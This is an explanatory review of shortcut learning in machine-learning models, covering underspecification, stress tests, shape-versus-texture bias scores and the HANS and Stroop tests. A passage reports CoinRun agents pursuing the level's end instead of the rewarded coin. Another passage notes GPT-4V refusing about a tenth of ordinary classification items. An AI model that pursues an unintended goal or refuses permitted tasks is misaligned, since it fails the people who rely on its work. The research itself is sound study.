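# Measuring Shortcut Reliance in AI Models: Stress Tests and Human-Model Error Consistency

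## What is a shortcut, and why does ordinary test accuracy miss it?

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples. Developers show it photographs with labels, or questions with answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match those labels or answers. The result is a *decision rule*, a mapping from every possible input to an output. Developers don't write this rule themselves and can't simply read it off a large neural network, so they usually judge it by its score on examples they held back from training. A high score shows that the rule works on examples of that kind, but not which rule the model has learned.

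That gap matters because most inputs contain several *cues*, properties from which a model could predict the answer. A photograph of a cow usually shows a cow-shaped object, a hide with a certain texture, and grass. The *intended solution* is the rule the designers wanted the model to use. Here that rule relies on the animal itself, so it keeps working when other cues change or disappear. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails where an unintended cue no longer predicts the answer. A classifier that relies on grass, for example, does well on typical photographs of cows but fails when the cow is on a beach.

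In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under the term "shortcut learning". One was a pneumonia detector that could tell which hospital had produced an X-ray, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, but its accuracy fell on scans from new hospitals. They also describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Psychologists have long guarded against over-reading such results by following Lloyd Morgan's 1903 advice not to credit an animal with a higher mental process where a lower one would explain the behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution in interpreting test scores.

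### Stars and moons

The main illustration from Geirhos and colleagues is a task so small that the candidate rules are easy to list. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. A three-layer fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, reached 100% accuracy in training and easily sorted new images made the same way. They then placed the shapes at random anywhere in the image. Accuracy on 2,000 such images was 51.0%, about what guessing would give. A rule based only on location would also score about 50%, since a randomly placed star lands in a "star" quarter about half the time.

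A convolutional network trained on the same images scored 100% on both sets. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, and this one then averaged the results over the whole image, which discards most information about position. More than one rule fit the training data, so the architecture determined which one the network learned.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, even though images of both shapes do. The next set contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of those overfit, meaning that they fail on new images of the same kind. The rest pass an *i.i.d. test* (for "independent and identically distributed"), which uses data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The innermost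 set contains the intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training set. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail on such systematically different data.

In the toy task at least three rules get that far:

| Rule | Images like the training set | Location randomised | Size randomised, location as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | correct | correct | correct |
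| Number of white pixels (moons are smaller) | correct | correct | fails |
| Quarter of the canvas | correct | chance | correct |

More i.i.d. testing cannot distinguish the rules in these rows. The accuracy of a rule f under a distribution P is the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) comes from P. If two rules agree on every input that P can produce, they have the same accuracy under P, and a larger test set only estimates that accuracy more precisely. Randomising location or size does distinguish the rules, but each change exposes only one of the two shortcuts.

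A preference for simple rules does not always favour the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example in which the intended rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains only two such strings, a list of the two can be shorter than the general rule, so a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule may pick the list.

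### When training leaves the rule open

Researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. One recent candidate, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer y that the core part lacks, so P(y | core, spurious) differs from P(y | core). In deployment, these two probabilities are equal. Under this definition, shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part.

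This definition is clear, but it doesn't cover the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the label of every training image, so location adds no information once the shape is known, yet the network still used location. The definition fits a different kind of failure, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two.

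One example of a *structural* failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image does not show, so the most accurate possible rule on those data has to use the ink. Using this shortcut therefore raises the classifier's score on the i.i.d. test.

*Underspecification* does not require such a conflict. A training pipeline (the data, model type and fitting procedure together) is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally on held-out data but follow different rules. The intended solution may be among them, but its score does not set it apart, so arbitrary details of training determine which model the pipeline returns.

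D'Amour and colleagues show the mechanism in a textbook model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D the number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early counts. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected in the version with the longer infectious period, compared with under 5% in the other. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues obtained peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value given to D in the fitting procedure.

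In neural networks, the arbitrary detail can be as small as the random seed, which made otherwise identical models in their experiments diverge on stress tests. A test result therefore describes one trained model and should be applied only with caution to the training recipe behind it. Where underspecification is the only problem, developers should also be able to steer training away from the shortcut without losing i.i.d. accuracy, whereas avoiding the surgical ink shortcut would lower that accuracy.

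### Shortcuts that come with the starting model

Developers often take a model already trained on a large general dataset and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. In image recognition, the general dataset is often ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the kind of object they show and intended to measure object recognition. Researchers train and test classifiers on ImageNet and build altered versions of it, so much of the evidence about shortcuts in vision concerns ImageNet models.

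An *inherited shortcut* is one that a model carries over from a pretrained model or from the data of an earlier, narrower task. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain why fine-tuning can leave such a shortcut in place. For a training example x with label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is (σ(w·x) − y)x, where σ turns a score into a probability, so each update is a multiple of a training input. If a direction in input space is orthogonal to all the new inputs, fine-tuning doesn't change the weight along it.

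Suppose a linear model's pretrained weights are (2, 3), and the second input coordinate records an unintended cue, say a yellow square in the corner. None of the new task's images contains the square, so their second coordinate is always 0, and so is the second component of every gradient. The second weight therefore stays at 3 however long fine-tuning lasts. The new task's i.i.d. test set has no yellow squares either, so it cannot reveal the problem, but a square that appears after deployment adds 3 to the score. Deep networks are not linear, and fine-tuning all their layers can change old weights in ways this example ignores, but it shows why fine-tuning on a dataset without the cue may not remove a model's reliance on it.

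In one medical case, a classifier may have inherited a shortcut from a pretrained model. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on the internal features of PubMedCLIP, a pretrained medical image model. Its class-balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but its performance differed between the two collections that supplied the test images. It classified every image from the older collection correctly, while in the newer, more varied one it raised false alarms on 40% of the scans from patients without COVID-19. When Kauffmann and colleagues traced what made PubMedCLIP treat two COVID-positive scans as similar, they found text printed on the images. This supports the idea that the classifier inherited a shortcut from PubMedCLIP. But the older collection contained no COVID-19 cases, so the classifier could also have learned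 from its own training data to treat signs of that collection as evidence against COVID-19. The difference in accuracy between the collections is not enough to determine where the shortcut came from.

The same concern applies to language models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats associations between events and answers in the pretraining text as a hidden influence on every later prediction. How much carries over from pretraining has to be measured in each case. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared social bias in CLIP models, which match images with text, before and after the models were adapted to new tasks. Across 28 rank correlations, no measure of bias showed a consistently strong correlation.

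### Stress tests

If i.i.d. accuracy cannot identify the rule a model uses, evaluators need to state how a model using the intended rule would behave, then look for violations. D'Amour and colleagues call this statement of expected behaviour a *contract*. An i.i.d. test checks one contract, about average performance on future data of the same kind. In a *stress test*, evaluators look for violations of other contracts by running the model on inputs chosen or built for that purpose. For stars and moons, one contract might be that accuracy does not depend on the shape's position. The fully connected network violates this contract, while the convolutional network satisfies it but may still be counting white pixels.

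D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types of stress test. A *stratified* test divides an existing test set by some attribute and compares the model's performance on the parts. One stratified measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, where the groups are usually formed by crossing the label with an unintended cue. The method needs some examples in which the cue and the label don't match in the usual way. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. The star-and-moon images include no such examples, so a held-out portion of them could not be stratified this way.

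A *shifted* test uses data from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution in a known way. One method is to apply a transformation T to every input and keep the label, so that (x, y) becomes (T(x), y). ImageNet-C does this with noise, blur and other corruptions. Another method is to collect new data, as in ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies shifted tests to robots. During training, it pairs each spoken or written task with an irrelevant visual cue. Ordinary tests keep those pairings, while shifted tests cross them, so that the cue matches a different task from the one in the instruction. The paper reports a shortcut rate, which is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instructed one. Accuracy alone would not distinguish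 these errors from failures caused by ordinary clumsiness.

Testing on shifted data can also miss a shortcut, because a model that relies on one may fail on some shifted test sets but not others. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives the conditions for shortcut reliance and for failure in a simple classifier with one stable signal and one shortcut cue. When the data are noisy, the classifier learns to follow the shortcut once the cue's average correlation with the label in training exceeds a threshold γ. It then fails on new data only if the correlation there is below γ, and it does worse than chance if the correlation is below zero.

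*Contrastive* tests group an individual example with edited versions of it in a *matched set* and score the set as a unit. For example, moving one star to another corner should not change the answer. This type also includes counterfactual edits and *contrast sets*, whose small changes usually do change the correct answer. The types overlap, though. D'Amour and colleagues cite ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that strong models got wrong, as a test stratified by difficulty, while Geirhos and colleagues list it among tests on data unlike the training set.

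Two other tools don't fit the scheme well. A *cue-conflict stimulus* is an input in which two cues point to different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It differs from the training data, but the usual score counts which cue the model followed, so it measures preference rather than accuracy. *Error consistency* compares which items a model and a second observer, often a person, get right and wrong, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two observers who both score 90% might miss the same items or entirely different ones, and their accuracy would not show which.

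### Relying on a cue and being able to use it

A model that fails a stress test can often still recognise the intended cue. *Reliance* is how far a model's outputs depend on a cue, and *cue sensitivity* is how well the model can recognise the right class from that cue alone.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird type always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, almost level with the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. The first network could therefore recognise the birds, but had been relying largely on the background to classify them.

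These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied much of the ability. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy cue in the top half and a harder one below. Even where worst-group accuracy was 0%, they could often recover the harder cue from the network's internal features. The exception was the pair of cues that differed most in difficulty, simple digits above photographs of cars and trucks, when digit and label were perfectly correlated in training. So a network can also lack the ability, and a test of reliance alone will not show whether it does.

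The distinction also matters for current vision-language models, which answer questions about images. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), most proposed remedies for their visual errors assume that the model cannot yet use the relevant evidence. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied three such models on twelve benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they gradually blurred the images, a substantial fraction of answers never changed and were still marked correct.

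Cue-conflict scores also need careful interpretation. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a model may follow one cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient, yet still depend mainly on another in natural images. The standard score is also a ratio, so it does not measure how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that identifies the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% with one that manages 80% and 20%. Both get a shape score of 0.8, although the first model identifies either cue in only 10% of the images.

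## Which cue does a model follow when two cues disagree?

By 2018 researchers had two incompatible accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects, one based on shape and the other on texture. In the more popular shape account, early layers detect edges and later layers combine them into parts and then whole shapes. The evidence for texture was that networks could still classify photographs after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. The sketch results were hard to interpret, though, because sketches differ from photographs in many ways, and a network may fail on them simply because it wasn't trained on anything similar. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore made images that looked more like photographs than sketches do, but combined the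 shape of one object with the texture of another.

### Building the images

They began with 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no comparable surface texture, so they used pictures crowded with bottles.

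Four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) then classified all 208 images, and Geirhos and colleagues replaced any image that at least one of them got wrong. Without this filter, if a network failed to answer "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, the reason could be that it relied on shape rather than texture, or that it couldn't recognise elephant skin even on its own.

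The next step was *style transfer*, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another. It runs both images through a pretrained network and extracts different information from each. For the object photograph, it keeps a layer's responses at every position, which preserve the layout. For the texture image, it keeps only how strongly pairs of feature detectors respond together. If F_ip is the response of detector i at position p, this summary is

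G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp

Summing over all positions discards the information about where things are. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its layer responses resemble those of the cat photograph and its G resembles that of the elephant skin.

The 160 photographs and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs, too many to show one person in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape category and texture category, 1,280 in total. In 16 of those combinations the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The resulting 80 images contain no conflict, so the score is based on the other 1,200.

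### From answers to a score

An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 narrow classes, so its output must be converted to broader categories before it can be compared with a person's answers. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the narrow classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) describes one way to score each category, by adding up the probabilities of all its narrow classes. For one ordinary cat photograph, ResNet-50 gave 71.1% to "tabby cat" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat", so "cat" would get at least 74.4%. The 17.3% it gave to "grey fox" would not count, because that class belongs to none of the 16 categories.

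Ten people classified the same 1,280 images in a darkened booth. Each trial began with a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds. (The main text of the paper gives 300 for the image, but only the appendix's figure of 200 fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds.) A noise pattern then covered the screen for 200 milliseconds to limit the visual system's feedback processing, which the networks lack. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They had first practised on 320 ordinary photographs. The instructions for the conflict images were neutral and told participants there was "no right or wrong answer".

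*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network chooses the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture category for 620 and some other category for 400. Its shape bias is 180/(180 + 620), or 22.5%. This calculation leaves out the 400 other answers and the 80 images without a conflict, which together make up 480 of the 1,280 trials. A score above 50% means that the network chooses shape more often than texture.

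People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. Much deeper, wider and more compact networks also favoured texture, and so did a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection. The size of the gap depends partly on the method. When Geirhos et al. cut object silhouettes out of texture images instead of using style transfer, people still favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly. Kim et al. and Burgert et al. have since challenged both the images and the score.

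### Changing the training data

Convolutional networks might rely on texture because of how they work, or because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. To separate these explanations, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A cat might now have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture no longer predicts the label. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one behind the conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by adapting to one algorithm's output.

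BagNets can only use small patches of an image and ignore how the patches fit together, so they can test whether local texture is still enough to classify the stylised images. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% of stylised images when trained and tested on those. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the same stylised test, so the shape information was still present and learnable.

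Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture, so the preference for texture isn't a fixed property of the architecture. The network trained on stylised images reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the standard network reached only 16.4% on stylised ones. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave 76.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, slightly better than the 76.1% from standard training.

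Photographs rarely look like paintings, so Hermann and colleagues asked whether more natural image changes would also lead networks to rely on shape. They first checked whether networks could learn shape easily. They used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to identify either the large letter or the small one. Both networks identified the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

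They then turned to *data augmentation*, the random changes that developers make to training images so that a network sees more variety. The standard recipe for ImageNet crops out a random region covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the picture. A small crop from a photograph of a cat may contain plenty of fur and hardly any outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Adding other changes one after another, with random crops, had a larger effect:

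| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops covering at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
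| + changes applied to 75% of images, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score is not only due to the network getting worse at texture. The first two changes did not lower ImageNet accuracy, but the later ones did. This would be expected if texture helps to predict ImageNet labels, for example by separating dog breeds with similar outlines.

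The training objective mattered less. SimCLR trains a network without labels, rewarding it for producing similar internal representations of altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for one trained with labels. But SimCLR also uses heavy colour distortion and blur. Hermann and colleagues compared it with a network trained on labels with the same augmentation, which scored 40.4%, so the augmentation seems to explain most of SimCLR's advantage. Other objectives raised or lowered the score. A network trained to tell how far an image had been rotated scored 32.3%, and one trained to recognise altered copies of individual images scored 14.4%. Replacing convolution with attention, in which the network learns how much weight to give to nearby positions, made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%).

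Even the standard networks retained shape information. Hermann and colleagues could read out the shape category of conflict images from the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The texture category was easier to read out, at 80.9%. The network was therefore fairly sensitive to shape even though it relied on it little.

Their comparison also showed that an architecture's name is not enough to identify a shape-bias score, because versions of the same architecture can score differently. AlexNet's shape bias was 42.9% in the version that Geirhos and colleagues first tested, but only 25.3% in a version written in another software library and trained with the standard random crops.

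More recent work has brought the shape bias of ordinary networks much closer to that of people. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed training images over time to imitate human vision from birth to age 25. The images start blurred, nearly colourless and low in contrast, and gradually become clear. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, this raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 34% to 90%. A milder schedule gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly better recognition accuracy than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%).

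Contrast mattered most. In a separate comparison, a schedule that varied only contrast gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for one that varied only blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that faint detail is largely texture, whereas strong contrasts at coarse scales mark an object's outline. Order also mattered, since a network that saw the same alterations in random order gave fewer shape answers.

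In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a frozen language model to help train image classifiers, for instance by encouraging classes with similar descriptions to have similar image features. This shifted the classifiers' choices from texture towards shape on images where the two conflict.

### Scores for newer models

Models trained on far larger collections than ImageNet no longer fit the 2018 pattern. The scores below come from two studies that used the original conflict images: Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, and Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

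| Model | Kind | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-21K | vision transformer | 42% | Jaini and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | vision transformer | 87% | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | matches images with text | 80% | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | matches images with text | 57% | Jaini and colleagues |
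| Parti | image generator | 92% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion | image generator | 93% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Imagen | image generator | 99% | Jaini and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | vision-language model | 48% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | vision-language model | 59% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | vision-language model | 64% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
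| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | vision-language model | 74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. The largest in the table, ViT-22B, has 22 billion adjustable weights, and its shape bias is within ten percentage points of people's. But larger models don't always have a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues found a lower one in an 8-billion-weight relative of CLIP than in a 5-billion-weight relative. They also report that the shape bias of one version of CLIP fell from about 60% to 32% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which again suggests that ImageNet training favours texture.

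The two CLIP rows need some caution. Jaini and colleagues obtained 80% with the single prompt "A bad photo of a ..." followed by the class name, but 57% when they averaged over 80 phrasings. Gavrikov and colleagues tried three sets of prompts on similar models and found little difference between them. The 80% may therefore depend on the wording of that single prompt.

The highest scores belong to image generators, which nobody trained to classify anything. To get a classification out of Imagen or Stable Diffusion, Jaini and colleagues add random noise to the test image. They then have the model remove the noise 16 times, each time with a prompt that names a different category, and take the category whose reconstruction comes closest to the original. In symbols, they choose the category y that minimises

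E[ w_t ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖² ]

where x is the image, x_t is the image with noise level t, x̃ is the reconstruction and w_t sets how much each noise level counts. The expectation E is an average over noise levels and random noise. For Stable Diffusion the comparison uses the model's compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. The method amounts to asking which category makes the image most probable, while an ordinary classifier estimates which category is most probable given the image.

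Why this favours shape is not settled. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) credits the noise removal, which tends to remove fine texture. Training a ResNet-50 on images with similar noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, which gives this explanation some support. But noise removal can't be the whole explanation, because Parti scores 92% without it, generating an image piece by piece much as a language model generates text. Imagen also worked from images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes some texture before classification.

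*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies models that combine generative and discriminative training in a mix set by a parameter α. These models can also refine a test image in small random steps towards versions to which they assign a higher probability. A few steps strengthened the shape bias when α was large, but moved the image towards its texture when α was small. Generative training may therefore affect the choice of cue by degrees.

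A model with a higher shape bias can be worse at recognising unusual images. Parti has a higher shape bias than ViT-22B, but across 17 sets of distorted or stylised images it averaged 58% accuracy, while ViT-22B averaged 80%.

Gavrikov and colleagues showed vision-language models one conflict image at a time and asked which of the 16 categories, listed as lettered options, described it best. Most models favoured shape, but much less strongly than people do. GPT-4V was an outlier. It also refused to answer for about a tenth of the images, but the shape-bias formula excludes refusals.

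Since these models take instructions, Gavrikov and colleagues could also test whether wording changes which cue a model prefers. By searching for effective prompts, they moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named either the shape or the texture category. Asking for the texture usually had more effect than asking for the shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. Instructions also had a limited effect on people in 2018. When the experimenters told them to ignore shape and name the texture, their shape bias dropped only to about 70%, although they may have found the textures hard to recognise.

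Lu and colleagues compared their developmentally trained network with a wide range of models, including large vision-language models, and none matched its shape bias. They also used a harder test, in which the elements of a natural scene together form an abstract shape. Their network identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15.2% for GPT-4o and 12.5% for Llama 4 Scout, even though the three large models were prompted to look for a shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the 2018 images. Newer models have since replaced all three large models, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

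### Words against ink colour

The same design works for other pairs of cues. In the Stroop task, a standard psychology experiment, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and must name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink agree. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, printed ten colour words in each of ten ink colours, which gives 90 conflicting images and 10 matching ones. Unlike the shape-texture images, these have a right answer once the question specifies the word or the ink.

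On the conflicting images, CLIP picked the correct word 97.8% of the time and the correct ink colour about 20% of the time. Teker and colleagues scored the two questions separately, so the figures need not add up to 100%. When they scrambled the letters into a meaningless word and kept the ink, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink colour, so its failure to name the ink on the conflicting images comes largely from the competing word.

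They also asked six models that generate text, "What color is the word in this image?" On the conflicting images, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, while LLaVA did so 54.4% of the time. The question could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names, so some answers that followed the word may reflect a reasonable interpretation. A clearer instruction did not always help. Qwen2-VL named the ink colour in 60.0% of conflicting images when the prompt asked for it, but in only 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the written word. Its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across further phrasings, so a single prompt would give a poor estimate of how strongly this model relies on the word.

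### Word overlap against sentence structure

Cues can also conflict in text, as in *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the usual training data, a second sentence that reuses words from the first very often follows from it. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words and ignoring sentence structure.

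McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set in 2019 to separate the two rules. "The judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the judge", though both sentences contain exactly the same words. HANS covers three kinds of overlap:

- The second sentence uses only words from the first, in any order, as with the judge and the pilot.
- The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The nurse near the pilot slept" contains "the pilot slept" but does not imply it.
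- The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit within the first. "If the nurse slept, the pilot sang" does not imply "the nurse slept".

The set has 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them the implication holds, so overlap and structure agree, and in the other half they conflict. A model that relied entirely on overlap would get the first half right and the second half wrong, scoring 50% overall. Guessing would also give 50%, so the two halves need separate scores.

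McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. The best was BERT, an early pretrained language model, with 84% accuracy on ordinary MNLI test data. On HANS, BERT was almost always right when the implication held. When it did not hold, BERT's accuracy was about 16%, 4% and 16% on the three kinds of overlap. The training data contained little evidence against the overlap rule. Among the MNLI training pairs whose second sentence used only words from the first, 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. The models did much better after McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, so here too the data strongly influenced which rule the models learned.

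Randomness in training also affected which cue the model followed. McCoy, Min and Linzen later fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on sentences that swapped subject and object, like the one about the judge and the pilot, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

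### A coin against the end of the level

For a system that acts, the competing cues can correspond to different goals. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In the ordinary version, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same reward, both in training and on new levels of the same kind.

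In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and picked it up mostly when it was in their way. Their retained skill distinguishes this result from an ordinary failure on unfamiliar input, but counting the coins collected would not reveal the difference.

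Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Even when that share was only about 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test.

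## How far can a shape-bias score be trusted?

Most of the evidence that ImageNet-trained networks prefer texture comes from one set of conflict images and one formula. Recent papers still repeat the conclusion. *ODF-Net* (2026), for example, describes standard convolutional networks as "often strongly biased toward local texture patterns". Burgert and colleagues deny this bias in the title of their paper, and Kim and colleagues argue that the conflict images are too flawed to give a reliable answer. Some objections apply to the networks' scores and others mainly to the human score, so they don't all count against the same claim.

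### Do the images separate shape from texture?

Style transfer is meant to copy only the texture of the second image, but Burgert and colleagues point out that it also copies colours and pieces of outline. In one image with the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs, contours from the chairs are visible, so a network that answers "chair" may be recognising part of a chair's shape.

Kim and colleagues tested the separation of shape and texture category by category. They compared how well ImageNet networks identified each shape in the conflict images with how well they identified it in silhouettes and edge drawings, which are purer versions of shape. Shape accuracy on the conflict images mostly followed accuracy on the edge drawings. If style transfer preserved the whole shape, it should also have followed accuracy on the silhouettes. Texture accuracy was also correlated with accuracy on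 the purer shapes, which suggests that the texture cue contained some shape information.

The texture also covers the background, while the object's shape takes up only part of the picture. A convolutional network combines evidence from all positions, so it receives more evidence for the texture category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on a version of the images with no texture in the background. Shape-bias scores rose substantially, although the shapes had not changed. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised the score about as much as training on stylised images did. But the background probably doesn't explain the whole result, since networks still favoured texture in the 2018 test with silhouettes cut out of texture images.

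### Can people recognise both cues?

A preference for one cue means little if the observer can't recognise the other. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time.

People also disagreed about the textures. Kim and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement among several raters for chance:

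κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is the average share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, and P_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means chance agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If chance agreement were 1 in 16, two raters would have agreed on about three quarters of the shapes but only a third of the textures.

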